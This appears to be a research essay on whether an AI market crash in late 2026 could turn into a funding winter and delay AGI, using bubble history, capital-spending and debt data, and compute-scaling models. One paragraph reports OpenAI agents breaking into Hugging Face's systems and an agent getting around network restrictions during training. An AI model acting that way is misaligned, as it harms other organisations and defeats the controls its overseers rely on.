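In 1995, Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the hype cycle, a popular model of how expectations for a new technology change over time. Publicity after a breakthrough raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". They collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products fail. Expectations then rise slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off once it is in ordinary use.

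In Gartner's hype cycle model, an AI winter would be a trough followed by recovery. The evidence that technologies follow this path is weak. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 onward, which included more than 200 technologies. Few moved along the curve as expected, and many appeared in only one year. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

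The curve seems convincing partly because people remember the technologies that recovered, such as the internet, and few now discuss those that stayed in the trough. AI fits the curve poorly because it has already had at least two peaks, and the curve has only one. The model also does not specify when its stages occur or how deep the trough is, so almost any fall in enthusiasm can count as the trough.

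### Perez on crashes and installation

The economist Carlota Perez gives the crash a more specific role in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five revolutions since the 1770s, from the first factories and canals to computers and telecommunications, each lasting about half a century.

In the first half, which she calls installation, investors chase quick gains and pay for far more infrastructure than current customers need. Share prices rise beyond what profits justify, then crash. A turning point follows, often a recession, in which governments write new rules and established companies take over from speculators. In the second half, deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy. One of her examples is Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, when shareholders lost fortunes but the lines stayed in use.

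If Perez is right, a crash is compatible with rapid progress and even helps it, because speculators pay for infrastructure that cautious investors would not have built. Ruchir Sharma, an investor and author, takes a similar view in The Week, expecting the damage from a burst bubble to be "severe but not permanent".

However, Perez's model rests on five revolutions, no better a sample than four winters, and she chose their boundaries after the fact. It is also unclear where AI fits in the model. She dates the computing revolution from Intel's 1971 microprocessor and has argued that AI is part of that revolution, which would put its great crash in 2000. A second crash now would fall in the deployment period, when her model does not predict one. Treating AI as a sixth revolution would make a crash fit the model, but it would contradict her own classification.

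### What steep price rises predict

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You provide better data on crashes in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases from 1926 onward in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the shares crashed, which they defined as falling by 40% or more within the next two years.

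The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can reliably recognise a bubble before it bursts. He was partly right, because average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low. Industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. But the risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise, from about 20% after a market-beating gain of 50% to about 80% after one of 150%.

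So a steep rise in AI shares made a crash roughly as likely as not, whatever the merits of the technology. This finding is only about prices, and the researchers did not measure whether an industry's products kept improving after its shares fell. The dot-com bust is the best modern example for that question.

### The dot-com bust

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, yet its annual sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. Pew Research Center surveys found that the proportion of American adults using the internet rose from about half to about 60% over roughly the same period.

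The companies that built the networks did much worse. Telecom companies had spent heavily on cables and equipment in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up and the networks were put to use, as Croucher (2026) recounts in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Shares in Cisco, which made network equipment, did not regain their March 2000 high until December 2025.

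This was a market crash in which the technology kept advancing, but it reduced interest in the field. The Computing Research Association counted about 16,000 new computer science majors at American research universities in autumn 2000 and about 7,800 in autumn 2006. Investment in telecom networks also fell steeply. By the funding and interest tests, network-building went through something close to a winter while internet use boomed.

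Internet companies could keep growing partly because the infrastructure lasted. A fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010. AI hardware ages faster. Google told investors in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A crash would also leave AI researchers with cheap computing power, but most of the hardware would need replacing within a decade.

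### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares had fallen and recovered several times in 2026 before the Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October. Over the next seven weeks, investors reacted to one piece of bad news after another.

The first large losses came on 29 October, when shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13%, the worst day in its history, after it reported sales and profits below forecasts and slower growth in its search business. In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres. Two days later, the Nasdaq was down 5.2% by midday (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

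Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent. Rising interest rates also made the industry's debts more expensive. In the week Anthropic went public, the Nasdaq lost 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Its drop on Friday 20 November wiped out its gains for the year. The Standard (2026) reported a calculation by the news agency AFP that the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in six weeks.

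The low point so far came on 25 November. CNA reported that the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, was briefly 20% below its October record. The main index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June peak. Chip shares had doubled before this fall, which would count as a crash by the 40% standard in *Bubbles for Fama*.

Some of the losses closely resembled those of 2000. In Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), the columnist James Mackintosh compares share-price falls from each year's high. Intel was down 64% in 2026 and 60% in 2000, Micron 53% and 63%, and Nvidia 48% and 62%. He concludes that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst, and that nobody could yet know whether a larger one was bursting too. In 2000 the worst was still to come. Cisco's shares had halved by the end of that year, and they halved again in the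 first three months of 2001.

Prices then partly recovered, and chip companies that had been among the biggest losers made some of the larger gains. Huang was back at Nvidia by 23 November. On 1 December, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 rose above its average of the previous 21 trading days for the first time in a month and a half. The index closed at 27,611 on 3 December, close to its level in mid-November.

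Most of the reported causes had little to do with whether AI works. An election, a scandal and higher interest rates can all lower the value of AI companies without making their models less capable. Investors did doubt that the companies would earn enough to justify their spending, but that was disappointment about profit. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) attributes Anthropic's record share price on 3 December to warnings about the security risks of AI. Investors were buying because they thought the technology was powerful enough to be dangerous, which is the reverse of what happened in the late 1980s.

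### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

An AI winter requires funders to spend less, but in the third quarter they spent more than ever. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. His count includes equipment that the companies acquire through finance leases.

| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
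|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

The October plans add up to $720–740 billion. In June, Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, put the total for the same four companies at up to $720 billion. Counts that include Oracle or the smaller cloud companies would be higher.

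Microsoft's capital spending plan fell by $5 billion between July and October because of a supply problem. The Taiwanese report *微軟資本支出低於預期* (udn, 2026) explains that outside companies were late delivering computing capacity to Microsoft, which had expected to spend $50 billion in the quarter.

The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. udn puts Google's 2027 spending above $300 billion, but the finance chief it quotes promised only a large increase and said details would come with the next results. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

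These statements date from late October, before the elections and most of the fall in share prices. The best later evidence is a forecast by Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic. After the elections, he still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. He also expected developers to drop at least a tenth of the AI data centres planned in the United States.

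Ives was predicting slower growth, which investors can easily mistake for a cut. If spending rose by 40% in 2027 and 10% in 2028, chip companies that had planned for another 40% would lose much of their value, even though AI spending would be at a record high. A market crash can therefore happen without a fall in funding. On the evidence available in early December 2026, AI companies had been through a market crash, but the field was not in an AI winter.

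### How a crash could become a winter

That could change, because the companies can no longer pay for everything themselves. Free cash flow is the money a business has left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald's four companies had a combined $62 billion of it over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising their spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, and at least $200 billion of that would have to come from higher earnings or outside funding.

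Debt is the most direct route from a crash to a winter. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described AI companies shifting from their own cash to borrowing at the start of the year, although it assessed the risks to the financial system as moderate. By November 2026, the largest cloud companies had sold more than $200 billion of bonds that year in the United States alone, according to a Swedish report, Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

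Much of the borrowing does not appear on their balance sheets. A hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that another company owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the ECB's estimate that eight companies had made more than $4 trillion of commitments of this general kind by mid-2026. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Most of this is money the companies have promised to pay in future years, not money they have already borrowed.

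If earnings disappointed, these commitments would gradually become ordinary debts on the companies' books, which would lower the companies' credit ratings and make new borrowing more expensive. The loans also last longer than many of the chips they pay for, so a company might have to buy replacements while still paying for the originals.

The first companies to run short of money would probably be neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million. Its adjusted earnings before depreciation and some other costs were $2.26 billion, enough to cover the interest. Whether the business is sound therefore depends heavily on how long its chips keep earning money.

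By 25 November some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18%, which means lenders saw a serious risk of not being repaid. The company had already ruled out new unsecured borrowing. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, quoted in The Standard's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally*, praised CoreWeave's results but warned that it would be "among the first and hardest hit" when the shortage of computing power eases.

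Trouble at the neoclouds could spread to their suppliers and customers. They would order fewer chips, so Nvidia would have less money to invest in its customers and back their loans. Nvidia has already promised to be more selective about such support. AI developers and hyperscalers that rent from the neoclouds would get less computing power. Mackintosh describes a possible cycle in which falling share prices lead companies to cut their plans, which hurts their suppliers and lenders and reduces demand again.

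Share sales are the remaining source of money, and AI developers without large profits depend on them most. ECB staff estimate that American companies will raise about $212 billion in initial public offerings in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Anthropic's sale alone raised $91 billion. When its shares fell 11% below the offering price within a week, other developers had reason to worry about how much they could raise. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, had already written off $3.7 billion in payments for data-centre equipment, and its shares fell 14% in one night, which added to fears that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

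Companies could still raise money this way if share prices fell. A company whose shares halved in value would have to give up twice as large a stake to raise the same amount. Funding would stop only if buyers no longer expected the shares to be worth much in the future, and Anthropic's record high two weeks after its sale suggests that they still did.

NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) pessimistically forecasts that in 2027 funding will dry up, the circular deals between AI companies will unwind, and only a handful of those companies will survive. Even this would not be a winter, because the column expects the survivors to become something like utilities and other businesses to make fortunes from cheap AI. A winter would also require customers to lose interest.

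### What would block it

Contracts are one obstacle to a sudden halt in building, because they make stopping expensive. CoreWeave has customer commitments worth $132.5 billion and expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months. Google has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services in future years, and has another $152 billion in similar obligations and leases that have not begun. But these contracts protect a supplier only as long as the customer can pay, and in a long slump Google would have to keep paying for capacity it no longer wanted.

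Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are financing much of this boom, as Slok (2026) points out in a paper for the ECB's annual forum. Unlike bank depositors, they don't need their money back overnight, so a panic is less likely to force them to sell. Slok's example is a pension fund that lends for 20 years against a data centre that lasts as long. The argument is good for buildings but much weaker for chips. Microsoft put about 75% of its third-quarter capital spending into short-lived equipment, so a long loan would match the life of the asset for only a minority of that spending.

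Patient lenders can use borrowed money too. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, quoted in ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*, said he was most worried because both the borrowers and the investors had taken on debt. The ECB does not think euro-area banks have large direct exposure to AI shares and loans, but it warns that losses could reach them through investment funds and other lenders.

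A government might also step in. Fear of Japan helped to bring British and American funding back in 1983, and fear of China could have a similar effect now. In early December dpa-AFX relayed a media report that President Trump had raised the possibility of a government stake in Nvidia. Rescuing one chipmaker would not replace hundreds of billions of dollars of private spending, but it would make it less likely that every funder would leave at once.

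The strongest protection against another AI winter is money from customers who find AI useful. Companies stopped buying expert systems that cost more than they saved, and patient lenders could not have changed that. If today's customers decide that AI also costs more than it saves, contracts and government support can only delay the cuts. But as long as customers keep paying, new owners could run the same data centres at a lower price even if many of the companies that built them went bankrupt, as the telecom companies did.

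## How slower growth in computing power would delay AGI

A long slump in funding would slow AI research mainly by leaving developers with less computing power. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call the growth in the scale of models the central driver of the past decade's progress. How much a slowdown would delay AGI depends on how much of that progress came from compute and whether anything else could replace it.

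### The inputs to progress

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these three gains gives 11.25, which they round down.

A winter would directly affect only spending. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the normal speed, so a six-year freeze in spending would cause a delay of a little over two years. But this assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate in a slump.

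*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by estimating how much of a gain in capability came from extra compute and crediting algorithms with the rest. Estimates for recent years range from threefold a year for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, to tenfold a year for the whole process. This method also credits algorithms with gains from better data. Developers have increased the amount of training data about 2.6-fold each year, and they also filter it more carefully and pay for specialised examples. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, part of what looks like free improvement costs money, and a slump would slow it.

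Progress in algorithms also depends on compute because researchers have to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments. With fewer chips, researchers could test fewer ideas and would have to test them on smaller models.

Small tests miss some of the best ideas, because many improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

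capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If both are 100, raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until T rises too. Real algorithms depend less on scale than this, but a developer whose compute had stopped growing would gain less from new ideas than the historical average.

### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their first equation makes the horizon, Y, depend on effective training compute:

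Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which they take from the economics of innovation, describes how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, k is a constant, and β and λ are positive. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems keep improving algorithms, and so themselves, without more computing power.

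Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k × A^(−β) × E^λ. As A rises, the first of the two powers pulls the growth rate down, while growing E pushes it up. The rate settles where the two effects cancel:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At current rates of growth, most of this adjustment takes months. Algorithmic progress therefore soon follows the growth of experimental compute.

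The first equation implies that the horizon grows at a rate of

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting gives their main result:

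growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's total research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates were constant, s was too. As long as s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Even with human researchers added to the second equation, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. This figure uses estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. The calculation leaves out AI researchers, which is the main reason to doubt the model.

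Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. For most of the data, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If s is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

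One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest ones with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the explained variation to 95%. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

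This is modest support from only two families of models. It also doesn't show that compute drives algorithmic progress, because the test holds algorithms fixed. The remaining bend in the line could mean that returns to compute are falling, in which case a slowdown in compute growth would cause a longer delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the bend, their estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

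### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. Compute on this path grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate and that a dollar would keep buying more compute each year, as before.

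AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the simple trend, but in 2033 on OpenAI's projected compute. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because a larger share of the progress needed comes after the fast years before 2028. For the same reason, a slowdown that hardly affects next year's models could delay AGI by a decade if AGI is still far off.

These dates now look too late. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, collects METR measurements that imply a doubling every three to five months, depending on the starting model, which is faster than the forecast's seven-month trend. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would go from four hours in March 2026 to a working month of 167 hours by about the end of 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the seven-year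 delay to this milestone would disappear.

The acceleration also casts doubt on the model. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a drop in doubling time from seven months to four implies that compute growth rose from fourfold to about elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Developers may have moved compute from other uses into research, and there is little public data on training runs since 2024. But better methods, such as training AI systems to reason at length before answering, probably contributed more than the model allows. Proportionality is still a reasonable approximation for a long slump, because better methods also need compute.

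### A stop-and-go path in numbers

METR's figure for the best model of early 2026 is a 16-hour horizon. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, so reaching it would take about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). At four months per doubling, models would reach a one-year horizon after 2.3 years, in mid-2028.

Suppose that two six-year AI winters begin before systems reach the target, and that progress during them runs at a tenth of its normal speed. Each winter then produces 0.6 years' worth of normal progress, which is a delay of 5.4 years. Together they delay the target by 10.8 years, from mid-2028 to early 2039. If the second winter began after systems had reached the target, the delay would be only 5.4 years.

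A slowdown to a tenth of normal speed is a severe assumption. In a normal year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and the hardware becomes 1.5 times as good, so compute grows 3.75-fold. If capability follows compute as Whitfill and colleagues propose, the delay from a slump depends on how far spending falls.

| Slump | Growth of compute during the slump | Normal progress made | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
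| Spending falls by a third and stays there for three years | 2.25-fold | 0.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Spending stays flat for six years | 11-fold | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Spending falls by about 80% over six years | 2.2-fold | 0.6 years | 5.4 years |

The first row is the mildest slump that meets the funding test for an AI winter. The last row produces the tenth of normal speed used in the example. Developers would keep using chips they had already bought, so the delays would probably be somewhat shorter. Even so, a flat budget here loses four years of progress out of six, about twice the earlier estimate, because algorithmic progress now slows along with hardware growth.

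A system with a 2,000-hour horizon could still fall short of AGI. It would fail half the time on year-long tasks, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose solutions a computer can check. A person who spends a year in a job also learns how the organisation works and decides what is worth doing. Hobbs and colleagues describe one possible 2030 in which AI systems do many month-long professional tasks on a computer but still struggle to keep learning or to cope with unfamiliar situations. If AGI needs abilities that longer training runs do not produce, it would be delayed even if compute kept growing without interruption.

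### What could slow the growth of compute

The most predictable limit is cost. According to Sina Finance's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆 监管重点转向电力与成本分* (2026), the Swiss bank UBS expected American investment in AI computing to reach about 3% of the country's economic output by 2027. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 7.5% of output in 2028, 19% in 2029 and 47% in 2030. No economy could sustain that unless AI made it much larger in the meantime. Spending will therefore have to grow more slowly within a few years even if investors stay enthusiastic. This is the best reason to expect compute growth to slow without a winter.

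The money may also buy less computing power. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who says that memory costs about five times as much as in early 2025 and storage about three times as much. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems would make it more valuable. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

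The best-known estimate of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, enough for the fourfold annual trend to continue until then. Electric power was the tightest limit. Chip production would have allowed about 9 × 10^29 operations, and the supply of data was very uncertain but probably less restrictive. Reaching that scale would require developers to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and the estimate doesn't show that they will.

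Later work from Epoch AI was less optimistic about timing. Edelman and Ho (2025) argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that bigger projects take longer to plan and build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a site that uses as much electricity as a city needs power plants, transmission lines and years of construction. Investors also want to see results from one generation of data centres before they pay for a much larger one.

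Data centre construction is already running late. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers would delay or cancel 30–50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026. Of the at least 16 gigawatts of capacity due that year, only about 5 gigawatts was under construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The main problems were shortages of power and of electrical equipment such as transformers, much of which comes from China. For 2027, companies had announced more than 25 gigawatts and were building less than 10.

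These figures partly measure how freely companies announce projects. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, summarises three industry studies from August that found demand, construction and investment were still accelerating despite the shortages. Unlike cancelled data centres, delayed ones also still add to the total when they open.

Local opposition causes more cancellations. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, little compared with the more than $700 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

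The November elections made the threat more serious. In August, UBS had thought a halt to American construction unlikely, although it expected residents' worries about electricity prices, water and land to force changes. After the vote for restrictions, it estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors seem to have taken the risk seriously. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that shares in GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centres, fell 7.5% on 5 November.

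Even if developers lost all of that capacity, the delay would be short. Suppose the world's AI computing power would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in 2028, with all of the growth in the United States. Losing 30% of the additions would leave computing power at 2.6 times its starting level, and normal growth would make up the difference in about ten weeks. If developers lost the same share every year, computing power would grow about a fifth more slowly. Local opposition would therefore have to spread much further, or last much longer, to delay AGI by several years on its own. Companies can also build in other countries, although they would need power and chips there too.

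A shortage of training data could limit the value of new chips. Developers have already used much of the good text on the public internet, and more compute helps less without new data. Genewein and colleagues think models could generate much of their own data by acting in simulations and in the real world. This should work best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and worst in fields where an expert needs several days to judge an answer.

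Developers can also slow down by choice, as some did in 2026. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its speed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Clark also describes a statement in which about 1,337 people, including senior staff from the main Western AI companies, asked the US government to help them pace progress. The pauses had little visible effect on the wider trend, and by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A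 pause of a few weeks delays AGI by a few weeks at most, and possibly less, because new chips keep arriving and the next training run can be larger. An international agreement that capped training compute for years could delay AGI as much as a winter would, but no such agreement existed in early December.

### Whether AI-run research could replace lost compute

The main reason to doubt these delays is that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. A company that could not get more chips would use the ones it had to run AI researchers that develop better algorithms. Each improvement would make those AI researchers more capable, which would lead to further improvements. The strongest version of this argument is that software improvements alone could sustain the loop. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility from their model, so the model is not evidence against it.

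The companies' own measurements show that AI already does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, puts Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80%, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared human researchers' decisions with those of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

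OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a September blog post, the programmer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from around $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August (Willison, 2026). He guesses that the researchers had just received the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

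Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use, and their research may have sped up much less. Writing eight times as many lines of code, for example, doesn't mean making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and in a METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

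Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help would be enough for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. They multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = r × u × 6.5

AI progress would speed up on its own if the product of three quantities were above 1, because each round of improvement would then cause a larger one. The first, r, is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. It is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the number of points the index rises when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. For the product to be above 1, u must be at least 0.15, or a 15% gain in research effort per point.

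To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the earlier model gave no help and recent ones make researchers four times as productive, productivity rises by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value was probably even further below the threshold.

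On the 9% estimate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. A loop of this strength speeds up progress, but progress still depends on growing inputs. In the same model, with all three numbers held constant, the loop multiplies the growth that comes from additional compute and staff by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If compute and staff grew half as fast, capability would also grow half as fast in the long run. Whitfill's rule of proportionality would therefore still hold even if AI did a good deal of the research, as long as the loop stayed below the threshold.

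This fits METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI-assisted research. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the speed.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Each additional point probably helps more than the last, because a model that can run a whole experiment saves more time than one that completes a line of code. In a note on the paper, two of its researchers at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

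If AI systems speed up AI research, the acceleration might fade. Automated researchers run on the same chips that experiments and training need, so a shortage of compute would limit them too. The best attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. If that is right, early results would exaggerate what the agents can do later.

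AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that process, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Progress would then slow until someone improved the other half. AI agents are well suited to optimising code when there is already a clear way to score it, but it may take a large and expensive training run to show that a new model design works.

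The main evidence that this is already happening is Ramez Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. During part of that time, the company's researchers were rapidly increasing their use of AI, so one would expect faster growth if the loop were close to sustaining itself. But four months is a short period, an improvement can take months to reach a new model, and OpenAI's own success rates on longer tasks are evidence against a slowdown. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

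Others expect much more once AI can do all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from past rates of improvement that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, partly because each cycle of feedback takes time. But it also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential and never run away to infinity. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed.

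The effect of a winter would therefore depend heavily on when it began. If one had begun at the end of 2026, when the loop was probably still below the threshold, AI researchers would have softened the slowdown without preventing it. If one begins after AI systems can improve their own algorithms faster than ideas get harder to find, falling budgets might delay AGI very little, though developers would still need enough chips for experiments and enough money to keep the chips running.

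## Arguments that present methods will stop short of general intelligence

Present methods cannot produce AGI if they have a technical ceiling below it, meaning a level of capability they cannot exceed however much compute, data and money developers put in. A shortage of inputs can look the same from outside, because models stop improving in both cases, but progress resumes when the shortage ends.

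A limit on one method holds back AI only until someone finds a better method. Expert systems reached such a limit in the 1980s, when adding rules made them harder to maintain and did not enable them to learn. Today's method is to train a large neural network to predict text and other data, then improve it through reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on tasks with checkable answers.

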